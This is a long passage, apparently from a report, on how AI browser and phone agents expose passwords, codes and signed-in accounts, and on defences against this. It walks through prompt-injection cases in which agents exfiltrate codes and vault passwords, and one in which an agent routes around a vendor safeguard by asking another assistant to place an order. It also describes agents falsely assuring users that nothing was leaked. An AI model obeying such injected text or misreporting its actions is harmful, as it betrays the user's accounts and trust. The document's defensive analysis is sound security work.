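Cloud AI providers may keep those images for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse, as Cen and colleagues point out, and sometimes longer in stored conversations. A home address or medical condition in the images can still be sensitive after a one-time code has expired.

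Cen and colleagues tested whether AI models could read private details in screenshots and whether they could work out details that no single screen showed. They created 50 fictional users, each with 25 kinds of personal information, including health, finances and relationships. The models combined clues from several screenshots, such as app icons and fragments of text, and reconstructed detailed profiles in roughly 60% to 70% of cases.

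The researchers then masked private information that the agent didn't need before sending the screenshots to the remote model. This reduced successful profiling by up to 58% but lowered the agent's performance by about 8%.

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these decisions screen by screen. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob. The agent has to find Bob and the photo, but while searching it may capture other people's messages and the user's family pictures. Hiding everything private would make the task impossible, because the photo and Bob's name are private too.

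CAPED first uses a small language model on the user's side to list what the task requires. It replaces names in the request with placeholders so that the remote model doesn't receive the names. At each step, CAPED identifies the app and the kind of screen, finds the pieces of text and the images, and decides which ones the agent needs. It masks the rest of the screenshot before the remote model receives it. If the agent needs something CAPED has masked, CAPED can reveal it temporarily and record that it did so.

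Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much the screenshots revealed in successful runs, giving some details more weight than others. The score fell from 0.766 with ordinary screenshots to 0.268 with CAPED, but only to 0.752 when just the text was protected. This suggests that removing names and numbers isn't enough, since photos and other visual clues can reveal a great deal.

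The agent completed 64 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks with CAPED's protection and 77 without it. This drop is larger than the one Cen and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different systems and measures, so the figures don't show which method is better.

CAPED is still a prototype. Its tests ran on a computer hosting the Android environment, so the results don't show how well it would run on an ordinary phone. When it doesn't recognize a kind of screen, it treats the screen as public and leaves everything visible. That helps the agent finish its task, but treating unrecognized screens as private would be safer for login and account pages. CAPED is designed to limit what an otherwise honest AI provider receives, not to deal with malicious apps or prompt injection.

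For passwords and codes, pausing screen capture would be simpler than deciding what to mask on each screen, and would probably work better. The agent could stop capturing whenever a login form is open and resume once the broker or the user has finished. Android already lets an app block screenshots of a sensitive window, although an agent that depends on screenshots would then need help to get past that window.

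A malicious app may be able to get around such a block. Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes an attack that researchers disclosed in 2025, in which an app with no special permissions works out what another app is displaying from tiny differences in how long the phone takes to process the image. In a demonstration, the app recovered a six-digit code from Google Authenticator in 22 seconds, while the code was still valid. The researchers confirmed the attack on Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones and the Samsung Galaxy S25, running Android 13 to 16.

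Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and released a patch that September, but the researchers quickly found a way around it. Google planned another fix for its December 2025 update. Kaspersky's article predates that update, so it doesn't show whether the fix worked. It reports no criminal use of the attack at the time, and no plans by phone graphics chip makers to fix the hardware weakness the attack relied on.

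Pixnapping doesn't depend on an AI agent, and a brokered fill would reduce the risk only slightly. A broker can enter a code without displaying it in another app, and the code should be in the form for much less than 22 seconds. But if the user also keeps codes in an ordinary authenticator app, an attacker could still target that app.

### What a brokered fill guarantees

If the broker and the agent's software work as described, the AI model never receives the password, and the password goes only to a website saved with it. A later injected instruction therefore can't extract the password from the agent, and the shopper doesn't have to change it if the AI provider's logs leak. She can also disconnect the agent without changing her passwords, although this may not close a session that is already open.

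This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the password. 1Password states that the agent's own safeguards govern what it does after logging in. The broker also cannot verify that the shopper wanted this login, so, as with a passkey, she can approve a genuine login for a task that an injected instruction started.

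## Accounts that are already signed in

A broker can keep the shopper's password from her agent, but an attacker may not need the password. If the grocery app is still signed in, the shop treats anything the agent taps there as the shopper's own choice. It can't tell whether a line in a product review prompted the tap.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate power, and someone without that power gets it to act for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

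Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

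According to Hardy, the compiler could overwrite the bills because it had permissions from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. No customer could have made the compiler overwrite the bills, because none had a capability for the billing file.

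An AI agent has the same problem, but it is harder to fix. The agent acts with the user's authority, but the text it works from comes from both the user and strangers. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't inherently separate instructions from data. David C expects developers to reduce the risk but thinks they may never remove it. The later results for Opus 5 fit this view so far, since they show much better resistance but not immunity.

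David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the shopper's agent from ordering anything once it had read another customer's review, and almost every page in a shop contains text by someone else. It seems more practical for the agent to lose only the powers that the order doesn't require, such as changing the account's recovery email.

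The same-origin policy in browsers prevents code on one site from reading another site's data. Android isolates apps from each other in a similar way. Neither protection stops an agent that can open two sites or two apps as the user from carrying information between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents.

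### Comet and the emailed code

The best-known early case comes from Brave, a browser maker that was developing its own agent. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a test of Perplexity's Comet browser in which the user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page. Comet followed hidden instructions in a comment on the page. It looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account and had Perplexity email her a one-time login code. It then read the code in Gmail, where she was already signed in, and posted the address and the code on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over her account with Perplexity.

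The user did nothing after asking for the summary. Comet could act in every account she was signed in to, which for many people would include a bank account. Summarizing a Reddit page required none of that access. Chaikin and Sahib therefore recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and giving it as few permissions as possible.

The researchers reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but a retest showed that the fix was incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved by 13 August. After publishing on 20 August, the researchers found that it still wasn't fully fixed and reported it again.

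Brave competes with Perplexity, and its researchers published a demonstration of the attack but didn't measure how often it worked. Still, Perplexity acknowledged the report, and the problem wasn't unique to Comet. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib called the problem a systemic challenge for AI browsers after testing other products.

### What an unlocked password manager exposes

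On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, announced a family of attacks it calls PleaseFix. In these attacks, ordinary content such as a calendar invitation redirects an agent during a routine task. One demonstration gave Comet access to files on the user's computer, and another gave it access to her password manager.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the second case. The user had the 1Password browser extension installed and unlocked. In the configuration the researchers tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website. When the user asked Comet to handle a meeting invitation, instructions in the invitation directed it to that website. Comet opened a saved login, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers.

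In a second version, Comet changed the password for the 1Password account itself. It also obtained the Secret Key, a code needed along with the password to sign in on a new device. An attacker with both could read everything in the vault and lock the user out. Comet told her that it had dealt with the meeting.

Domain matching only controls where 1Password fills in a password, so it did not apply when Comet opened 1Password's own website as the user. That site is supposed to show people their saved passwords. A brokered fill would have the same gap if the agent could also open the vault. Zenity Labs notes that multi-factor authentication on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from signing in, but Comet could still have read individual entries.

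1Password and Zenity agree that the attack didn't break 1Password's encryption or exploit a flaw in its software. 1Password decided in November 2025 that the behavior wasn't a vulnerability in its product, but still made changes. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) announced a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to the website. It also advised people to lock the extension when browsing untrusted content and to turn on confirmation before it fills in sensitive details.

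Hall and Sen point out that the extension can fill or access only one item at a time and has no command to export the whole vault. This limits how much an attacker can steal quickly, but it matters much less if the attacker takes over the account and can read the vault later.

On 13 February 2026, Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users block the agent from particular sites. Zenity Labs considers site blocking the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the model has read, and it would have prevented the whole attack on the vault.

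When Zenity Labs published its findings, users had to turn on the site block and 1Password's new protections themselves, so someone who had never heard of the attack was still exposed to much of it. Automatic sign-in is hard to justify in a tab that an agent controls, though it's reasonable when a person is browsing. 1Password's later Agentic Mode suggests that the extension can sometimes recognize tabs controlled by an agent.

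In August 2026, Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* extended the work to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The Atlas case is the closest to the grocery order. The agent filled the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from placing the order, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to do so with the user's saved card. The attacker didn't need the card number, and checking the shop's identity wouldn't have helped because the shop was genuine, unlike the one in Guardio's fake-shop test.

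A malicious email took effect when a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize her inbox. The agent exposed her Gmail messages, shared her entire Google Drive with the attacker and helped take over several accounts. Zenity says the attack worked even when the user had set Claude to ask before acting.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that there was no patch for the Claude or Atlas findings. Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative", and OpenAI had acknowledged its report. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, some of the five vendors issued patches, while others described the behavior as intended. OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August.

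Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings, and its demonstrations show which attacks are possible but don't give success rates. It reported the Claude attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, before the improvements in Opus 5, so a current model might resist some of them. All the demonstrations used desktop browsers.

### Why one-time codes protect less

A one-time code is a useful second check because someone who steals a password usually doesn't have access to the owner's phone or email. Attackers often get around this by persuading the owner to pass on the code. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites a 2017 experiment in which this worked half the time with codes Google sent by text. If an agent can read the owner's messages, the attacker can try to mislead the agent instead, and the owner may never learn that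 a code arrived.

Password resets make this worse because many services let a user choose a new password after entering a code from her email, so the code becomes the only check. Zenity used this weakness to take over Slack and X accounts. The attacker started a login or password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the code and passed it on. Signing out of an account therefore may not protect it if the agent can read the inbox that receives its reset codes.

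A phone holds the grocery app, text messages and email, and often an authenticator app that generates sign-in codes. This is usually fine when a person is using the phone, because a remote attacker can't see the codes. But an agent that can open all these apps could give the attacker a way to get the codes.

The risk depends on which apps the agent can use. If a session in Android's framework for preinstalled assistants includes only a grocery app, the agent shouldn't be able to open the user's text messages to find a verification code. Email is harder to keep from the agent because Gemini can also reach Gmail through a connector. Google tells users of Chrome's agent to be especially watchful when a task uses connected apps in the same chat. An independent agent with accessibility access may be able to read codes in any app it opens.

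The agent doesn't need to read the code to finish a login. The phone's keyboard or a password manager could put it straight into the form while the software around the agent hides the message from the agent. This would protect the code only if the software also kept it out of later screenshots and inbox searches. A passkey that requires a fingerprint would be better than a code, provided the service also stopped accepting emailed codes for account recovery.

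### Private facts revealed by an agent's choices

Even without an attacker, an agent can reveal what it has read in one account. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check her role in a trade union and then register her for a community event. The event's website lets people register through their union, through another organization or as individuals. If the agent chooses the union, its choice reveals her membership to the website. Agents that had read about her membership chose the union in 90.3% of sessions.

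The researchers built 100 tasks around 20 kinds of private information. In each task, the agent had to read a record on one website and then do something on another. The second website offered an option for each possible fact about the user, such as each occupation, and a general option that completed the task equally well. The user's instructions included "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

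Shahriar and colleagues ran the Browser-Use agent with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 7,630 of the 9,760 sessions, the agent visited the first website before the second. In the other 2,130, it went straight to the second website, which showed what it would choose without having learned anything about the user.

Agents that had read the private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions, ranging from 56.6% with Gemini to 69.9% with GPT-5.6. They chose the general option in only 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that hadn't visited the first website. The researchers varied the fact and shuffled the options, so a preference for a particular answer or position is unlikely to explain the difference.

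Agents that had information about the user chose the revealing option in a larger share of sessions than agents that had none. The difference averaged 83 percentage points across ten kinds of information, including occupation, subscription level and account security settings, but was less than three points for the user's bank or health provider. The agents often avoided naming another company where the user had an account, but they seem not to have recognized that opening a help page for a particular subscription could also reveal something.

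The results for security settings are relevant to account theft because the tests included an account's two-factor method and recovery options. An attacker who knew either could use it to choose how to break in.

The agents' statements about their actions were unreliable. In 18.1% of the sessions with a private fact, the agent noted before reaching the second website that it wouldn't share the fact, yet it revealed it in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. A user would need a record of the agent's actions to discover the leak.

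The study probably overstates how often users would object. Someone who asks for help with her subscription may be happy for the agent to open the page for her plan, even if she has told it not to share personal details. The study also didn't compare the agent with people doing the same tasks. The websites were simple imitations, and the agent kept its full history as it moved between them.

Keeping that history seems to be a large part of the problem. When the first task depended on the private fact, agents wrote it in their notes in 93.3% of sessions, and in 25.5% when it didn't. Once the fact was in the notes, they revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Shahriar and colleagues suggest having agents carry forward only what the next task needs. The user would sometimes have to repeat herself, but the grocery shop would be less likely to learn something her agent had read in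 her doctor's message.

### Reducing what a signed-in agent can do

Locking the password vault sooner reduces the time in which an agent can misuse it. With a one-minute limit instead of eight hours, the shopper would have to unlock it more often, which takes only a moment if her phone accepts a fingerprint. But she will often unlock the vault because the agent needs a login, so it may be open when the agent reads something malicious. Approving each fill without opening the whole vault to the agent avoids this. Locking the vault also doesn't protect accounts that are already signed in.

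OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* described a signed-out mode for its browser agent. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the agent wouldn't use existing cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in, or log in to any account without the user's specific approval. OpenAI promises "account login support" in the products that replaced Atlas, but its announcement, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, doesn't mention a signed-out mode.

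How well a user's signed-in accounts are protected depends on where the agent runs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. An agent in a browser extension can use the accounts open in the user's own browser. An agent that starts a clean browser on the user's computer begins signed out but can still reach the user's files. An agent in an isolated remote browser starts without access to those accounts or files, although some services keep the logins the user enters there for later sessions.

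Google's phone agent is closest to the first arrangement, because the apps on its virtual display are the user's own and are already signed in to her accounts. Gemini Spark's remote browser is an example of the third.

Working signed out barely limits the agent when it is comparing prices, but it can't find the shopper's repeat order, which is in her account. She would have to log in herself or list the groceries again. A signed-out mode is therefore a good default for research but a poor one for shopping at a familiar store.

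If the shop built such accounts, she could instead give the agent its own account with fewer rights. Ideally, it could fill a cart but not see her saved cards, change her address or read her messages. This is close to Hardy's capabilities, because the agent would have permission only for its job.

Without the shop's help, the shopper could open a second ordinary account with a separate email address and a card with a low spending limit. If someone misused it, her losses would be smaller, and reset codes for her main accounts would go to an inbox the agent couldn't read. But her order history and loyalty points would stay in the old account, and she might have to switch accounts whenever she wanted to shop herself. Most people probably wouldn't put up with this for groceries. Zenity's simpler advice, as Notebookcheck reports it, is to keep important accounts, such as a main mailbox, out of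 AI browsers. An agent in such a browser then couldn't help with email.

Asking the user to authenticate again before a dangerous change looks like the best compromise. Services could require this before anyone changes a password or recovery email, adds a payee to a bank account, or sends an order to a new address. People rarely make most of these changes, so the extra step would cause little inconvenience. The shopper would have to authenticate again for this order because it is going to a new address, but not when she reorders to the same address.

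Asking for a password is a weak check if the agent can get a password manager to supply it. In Zenity Labs' account takeover, Comet used the unlocked password manager extension to fill in the current password when it changed the account's password. An emailed code is similarly weak if the agent can read the email.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two conditions for treating an approval as a second factor for an agent's action. The agent must not be able to give the approval itself, and the approval must name the exact effect. A fingerprint prompt from the phone's operating system could meet both if it showed, for example, the new recovery address. If the prompt only confirmed the shopper's identity, she could still approve the wrong change.

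Requiring authentication before account changes doesn't protect information that the agent only reads. It wouldn't have stopped Comet from finding the code in Gmail, since opening an email changes nothing in the account. Asking for a fingerprint before opening every message would make email tiresome to use, so it's better to keep the agent out of the inbox unless the task requires access.

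## Limiting which apps, sites and data an agent can reach

Keeping an agent out of a shopper's inbox protects the security codes in it, even if hostile text in a product review has already misled the model. Limits on other apps, sites and data work the same way. But these limits also reduce what the agent can do, so the case for them depends on how well models resist hostile text without them.

### How often phone agents follow hostile text

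Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, tested agents against misleading text that a stranger could put in an ordinary app, such as a product listing, post or message, without having any software on the phone. They simulated short pieces of this text in 12 Android apps and gave six agents 122 tasks. They counted an agent as misled if it tapped a particular wrong target or ended the task early.

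The text misled the agents in 42.0% of runs on average, and their task completion rate fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. The only commercial agent, UI-TARS-1.5, was misled in just 8.8% of runs. Liu and colleagues think its special training on app interfaces helped, but one agent is weak evidence for that.

Most of the other agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which are now very old. The researchers also tested models on more than 3,000 scenarios built from single screens of commercial apps. GPT-4o chose the misleading action 53.9% of the time, GPT-5 17.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 13.7%. GPT-5 chose it most often (24.5%) when given both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, and least often (11.5%) when given only the text. Training a small model further on examples of misleading text gave it only limited protection.

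These figures count wrong taps and abandoned tasks, not thefts. They also come from attacks the researchers fixed in advance, which may make agents look safer than they are. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated system adapted to each agent, with up to 15 attempts per scenario. Against an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time and the adapted ones 85.1%. For the two other agents, the rate rose from 8.0% to 86.3% and from 34.5% to 85.1%.

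The 83 scenarios covered 12 apps on emulated Android 14 phones. Thirty-nine required the user to have installed an altered copy of an app, and the attack counted as a success if the agent accepted a fake dialog. The other 44 required only text in a message, post or similar content. In those 44, the adapted attacks still succeeded against Gemini 81.8% of the time.

A real attacker usually can't watch a victim's agent and retry an attack 15 times, but could practice on another copy of the same agent. The victim might not notice a successful attack. When attacks aimed at stealing or altering data succeeded, the Gemini agent still completed 68.1% of the tasks it could normally complete.

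Newer models can resist much better than this, as Anthropic's Opus 5 did in the tests described earlier, but those tests weren't on phones. Although no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, that result is statistically compatible with attackers succeeding about 2% of the time, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks.

Even a low attack success rate can put many users at risk over repeated encounters. If each hostile encounter independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, about 63% of users who met 100 of them would fall victim at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 0.1% chance, about 10% would.

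This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. It counts encounters with hostile text, not every page an agent opens, and most people probably meet such text rarely. It also assumes that encounters are independent, which they aren't. A model that has resisted one attack will probably resist an exact copy, which would lower the total, but attackers can change what they send. Still, the calculation shows why a rate that looks negligible in a test may matter for an agent that someone uses every day for years. Some attacks will get through, and the damage depends on what the agent can reach.

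### How Android confines Gemini

Google's phone agent uses Computer Control, Android's framework for preinstalled assistants. Google documents the framework's main steps, and reporters have found more details in Android's code and on their own phones.

The assistant first needs a privileged permission. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), based on code in a test version of Android 16, reports that the assistant's signing certificate must also be on a list in the operating system. So an ordinary app the shopper downloads can't get this permission just by asking her.

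The assistant then requests a session for the apps it needs. Siddiqui found that each app must be on an allowlist that Google sends to phones from its servers. Each entry contains the app's package name and signing certificate, so only the official Play Store version qualifies. This check should stop Gemini from working in even a convincing imitation of the grocery app. Many password managers failed to make the same check in the 2021 tests.

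If the user agrees to the session, Android opens the app on the virtual display. Google compares this to casting, in which a phone sends an app to another screen.

Using a separate display is tidier than the approach in Google's earlier demonstration of a phone agent, which combined screen recording with Android's accessibility features. That agent took over the real screen, so a call or notification could interrupt it. With a separate display, the agent's screenshots presumably don't include private messages that pop up while the shopper is using her phone.

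According to Android Authority, the framework can also stop the assistant from opening or operating any app outside the session. This may be the most valuable restriction, because it doesn't depend on the model to enforce it. In the action-rebinding attacks described earlier, agents told to use only certain apps couldn't reliably enforce the rule themselves.

The user can watch the work on a second, interactive copy of the display. Resizing that copy doesn't disturb the app, and Android passes her taps to the original, so she can step in. She has to unlock the phone before a session starts, but the code lets the virtual display stay unlocked after she locks the phone again. She can therefore put the phone away while the agent works, but then she can't see what it is doing.

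| Restriction | Basis |
|---|---|
| Only preinstalled assistants with a privileged permission can use the framework | Google's documentation |
| One session at a time, with up to six apps | Google's documentation |
| The user must give permission for the apps | Google's documentation |
| The assistant's certificate must be on a list in Android | Android Authority, from test code in October 2025 |
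| Android can keep the assistant out of other apps | Android Authority, from the same code |
| Each app must match an entry on Google's allowlist | Siddiqui, from phones in November 2026 |

Siddiqui's list of 134 apps is still growing. The number on the stable version of Android rose from 106 to 114 in two days. If Google can add apps this quickly, it can presumably also remove one that turns out to be dangerous. But the shopper may not know which of her apps Gemini can now use.

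Google lets users choose whether Gemini may always use screen automation, must ask every time, or may not use it at all. 9to5Google found that asking every time was the default in an earlier test version. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promised to add switches for individual apps later in 2026, which would let someone allow a grocery app and permanently exclude a banking app.

Google also planned to show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) describes a test version of a dashboard for AI agents, apparently including those from other companies. A user could learn from such a record that an agent had opened an email app during a grocery order, but only afterward.

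If the agent's session included only the grocery app, a review containing malicious instructions couldn't send the agent to the shopper's other apps. It could still get the agent to change the delivery address, because that setting is in the grocery app. Google designs Gemini to restrict itself to relevant actions as well as relevant apps, but warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection.

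A session with several apps gives an attacker more opportunities. In Jin and colleagues' tests, attacks on the Gemini agent succeeded in 90.8% of tasks that used more than one app and 77.8% of those that used only one. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the number of apps may not explain the difference. Still, an assistant should request access only to the apps it needs.

Gemini's connected apps are a separate route to the user's data. They have their own settings and stay on when screen automation is turned off, so a user who has kept the agent out of the Gmail app may still have given it access to her email through a connected app. Google also warns that Gemini can share information from a chat with connected apps. To limit the agent's access, users would have to check both settings, which is a lot to expect of someone who only wants help with a routine task.

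### How Chrome limits an agent's sites

A phone agent can work with a fixed list of approved apps, but a fixed list of approved websites would make a browser agent much less useful. In December 2025, Google described on its security blog a design for Chrome that sets limits for each task instead. It separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type.

If the shopper wanted the ingredients for a particular recipe, the agent might be able to read the recipe site but act only on the grocery shop's site. Hostile text on the recipe page could still mislead the model. But if the agent then tried to enter the shopper's address on a third site, the browser should block it, because that site wouldn't be part of the task.

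Iqbal adds that Chrome doesn't show the agent frames that come from sites unrelated to the task. A frame is a separate page inside the main one, and advertisements often appear in them. Because the agent never sees these frames, it can't follow instructions in them.

Chrome also uses a second model to compare each proposed action with the user's request. This model isn't given the page's content, so hostile text on the page can't influence it directly. It could reject an attempt to open the shopper's account settings when she had asked only for milk. It would probably be less useful when the wrong action looks normal, such as adding a more expensive brand of milk to the cart, because it has little information about the alternatives.

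Chrome's auto browse now runs on Android, so these protections probably apply to websites on phones too. They don't automatically cover Gemini's work in other Android apps. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google said it was building similar safeguards for those apps, which suggests they weren't yet finished.

### Separating a site's own content from everyone else's

Limiting which sites an agent can reach leaves a gap, because advertisers, payment companies and other outside parties often supply code that writes directly into a site's pages. The browser then treats what that code writes as the site's own. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real home pages, the browser's usual records missed 58.7% of the elements that outside parties had created or changed.

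Iqbal's INTACT system, a way to control what an agent does with each element, tries to close this gap. It relies on what Iqbal calls web semantics, the rules for what each part of a page can do. For example, a button can submit a form, but a paragraph can't, whatever text it contains.

As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element. It selects the part of the page that seems relevant and shows it to the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the actions chosen so far, but without the other elements' text. The model decides whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. Ordinary code then ties the action to that element, rejects any action the element doesn't support, and prompts the user before acting on content from an outside party.

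A hostile paragraph can still fool the model while the model is reading it. But at that point the model can act only on the paragraph, which has nothing to click. When the model reaches the button for changing the delivery address, it no longer has the hostile text.

Iqbal instructed the model, GPT-6 Luna, to obey any instructions it found on a page, in order to test what a fully misled model could do. The 73.1% success rate against a conventional planner is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks on GPT-6 Luna would normally succeed.

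INTACT was most effective against hostile text that tried to make the agent use a different part of the page; only 8 of 545 such attacks got through its planner. When the attacker supplied a text box or button, 132 of 546 attacks reached a consent request, usually because the button looked like the next step in a form. The conventional planner copied information from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's box in 345 of the 546 attacks, while INTACT never did.

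Iqbal gives an example that combines this problem with hidden fields. A payment company adds an invisible box to its card form and asks for the contents of the shopper's cart. The conventional planner filled in the box, but INTACT's planner couldn't, because it didn't have the product names when it decided what to do with the box.

The protection makes the agent much slower. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and made 55 calls to the model instead of one. The cost was small, at about 0.45 cents per task compared with 0.21 cents. Iqbal estimates that running many of the calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

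INTACT also makes some tasks harder, because the model can't directly compare the prices of two cartons of milk, for example, if it never sees them together. An AI judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's. It couldn't decide about roughly a third of each planner's plans. Iqbal didn't carry out the plans, so the study doesn't show how many tasks either planner would have completed.

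On ordinary pages, INTACT would have asked for consent during 112 of the 1,091 tasks. About half of these requests were about cookie notices or similar dialogs, and 22 came up because a company kept part of its own site under a different domain. Asking about harmless things this often might teach people to approve requests without reading them.

The approach could probably work on mobile websites, which have much the same structure as desktop ones. It would be harder to use in native apps, where an agent working from screenshots has no record of who wrote each line. Even on the web, INTACT trusts whatever the shop's own server sends, which would usually include customer reviews. A review still couldn't influence the agent's decision about another element, but a link inside the review might not trigger a consent request.

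### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, first gave its phone assistant much broader access. On 1 December 2025, it announced the assistant, which is based on its Doubao AI model, and a ZTE phone that came with it, the nubia M153. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) describes Doubao as a system-level assistant with elevated permissions, designed to operate a phone much as a person would.

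Some of China's most popular apps soon stopped working with ByteDance's AI phone agent. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported that Tencent's WeChat warned users of an abnormal login environment and logged them out. Banking apps also blocked the agent. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists other apps that reportedly barred or restricted users of the phone it runs on, including Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay.

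Tencent denied targeting the phone. According to Lawfare, WeChat said the phone had triggered the app's high-risk security controls. This is plausible, because an app may be unable to tell an assistant's simulated taps from those of malicious software. But Tencent and Alibaba also compete with ByteDance, and an assistant that operates their apps could come between them and their customers.

ByteDance responded by limiting what Doubao could do in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). The company released a consumer version in September 2026 on a new phone, the nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that this version came with a protocol that let apps limit automation, and a promise that Doubao would respect refusals.

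For the first 30 days, Doubao could operate only system apps, apps from ZTE and ByteDance, and a few others whose developers had agreed. Wallstreetcn's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* reports that Doubao then began opening its automation to every app that hadn't refused. By 14 October, 151 apps had refused, including 65 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates. People could still use these apps by hand.

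Developers who refuse later should get a response within three working days, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). The protocol also lets a developer set different rules for different pages and actions, so a grocery shop could let Doubao fill a cart but keep it away from the delivery address. Gemini's allowlist, as Siddiqui describes it, covers whole apps, so Doubao's protocol looks better in this respect.

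Doubao's default is worse than Gemini's because it lets the assistant use an app even if the developer has never heard of the protocol, whereas Gemini can't use an app until Google has added it. The protocol also appears to rely on Doubao's own software to enforce the rules. A limit that Android enforced would be more reliable if hostile text had misled the assistant.

The banks' objections go beyond mistaken taps. FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026) reports 155 refusals. In it, a manager at a regional bank lists account security, data leaks and unclear liability as concerns, and points out that an assistant recording the screen can also capture notifications and private chats. An analyst adds that the assistant's accessibility permission lets it read everything on the display.

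Other refusals are harder to explain by security alone. The list includes the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, which both compete with Doubao. Yicai Global notes that the list doesn't include reasons, so users can't tell whether an app refused in order to protect them or its own business.

Refusing automation may not end the conflict either. On 24 September, owners of the new phone reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had logged them out. Doubao said it hadn't performed any operations on Tencent's game systems. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October, but some apps may be reacting to the phone itself rather than to what the assistant does.

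### Who chooses the permitted apps

Google's allowlist avoids some of these problems but gives Google a great deal of influence over which businesses its agent can use. In India, Siddiqui found the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit on the list but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Someone who wants Gemini to order dinner has a reason to choose Zomato, even if she would otherwise prefer Swiggy.

The security argument for an allowlist doesn't answer this objection. A matching certificate proves that an app is the genuine Swiggy, but it doesn't show whether Swiggy is safer than Zomato. Google has publicly named only a few apps and otherwise refers to "select apps". Without published criteria, a rejected developer can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether security was a factor in the decision.

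Google responds that the list will grow and that developers have other ways to reach its assistant. *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes two of them. Apps can offer particular functions to agents on the phone through AppFunctions, or from their developers' servers through the Model Context Protocol. Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" of these routes, whereas the preinstalled assistant is in control when it operates an app's screen.

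A third option may help developers whose apps aren't on the allowlist. Diaz (2026) reports in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too* that Google opened sign-ups in October for a preview of a platform that connects apps to Gemini and Search. The preview isn't general access, and developers have to do extra work that apps on the allowlist avoid.

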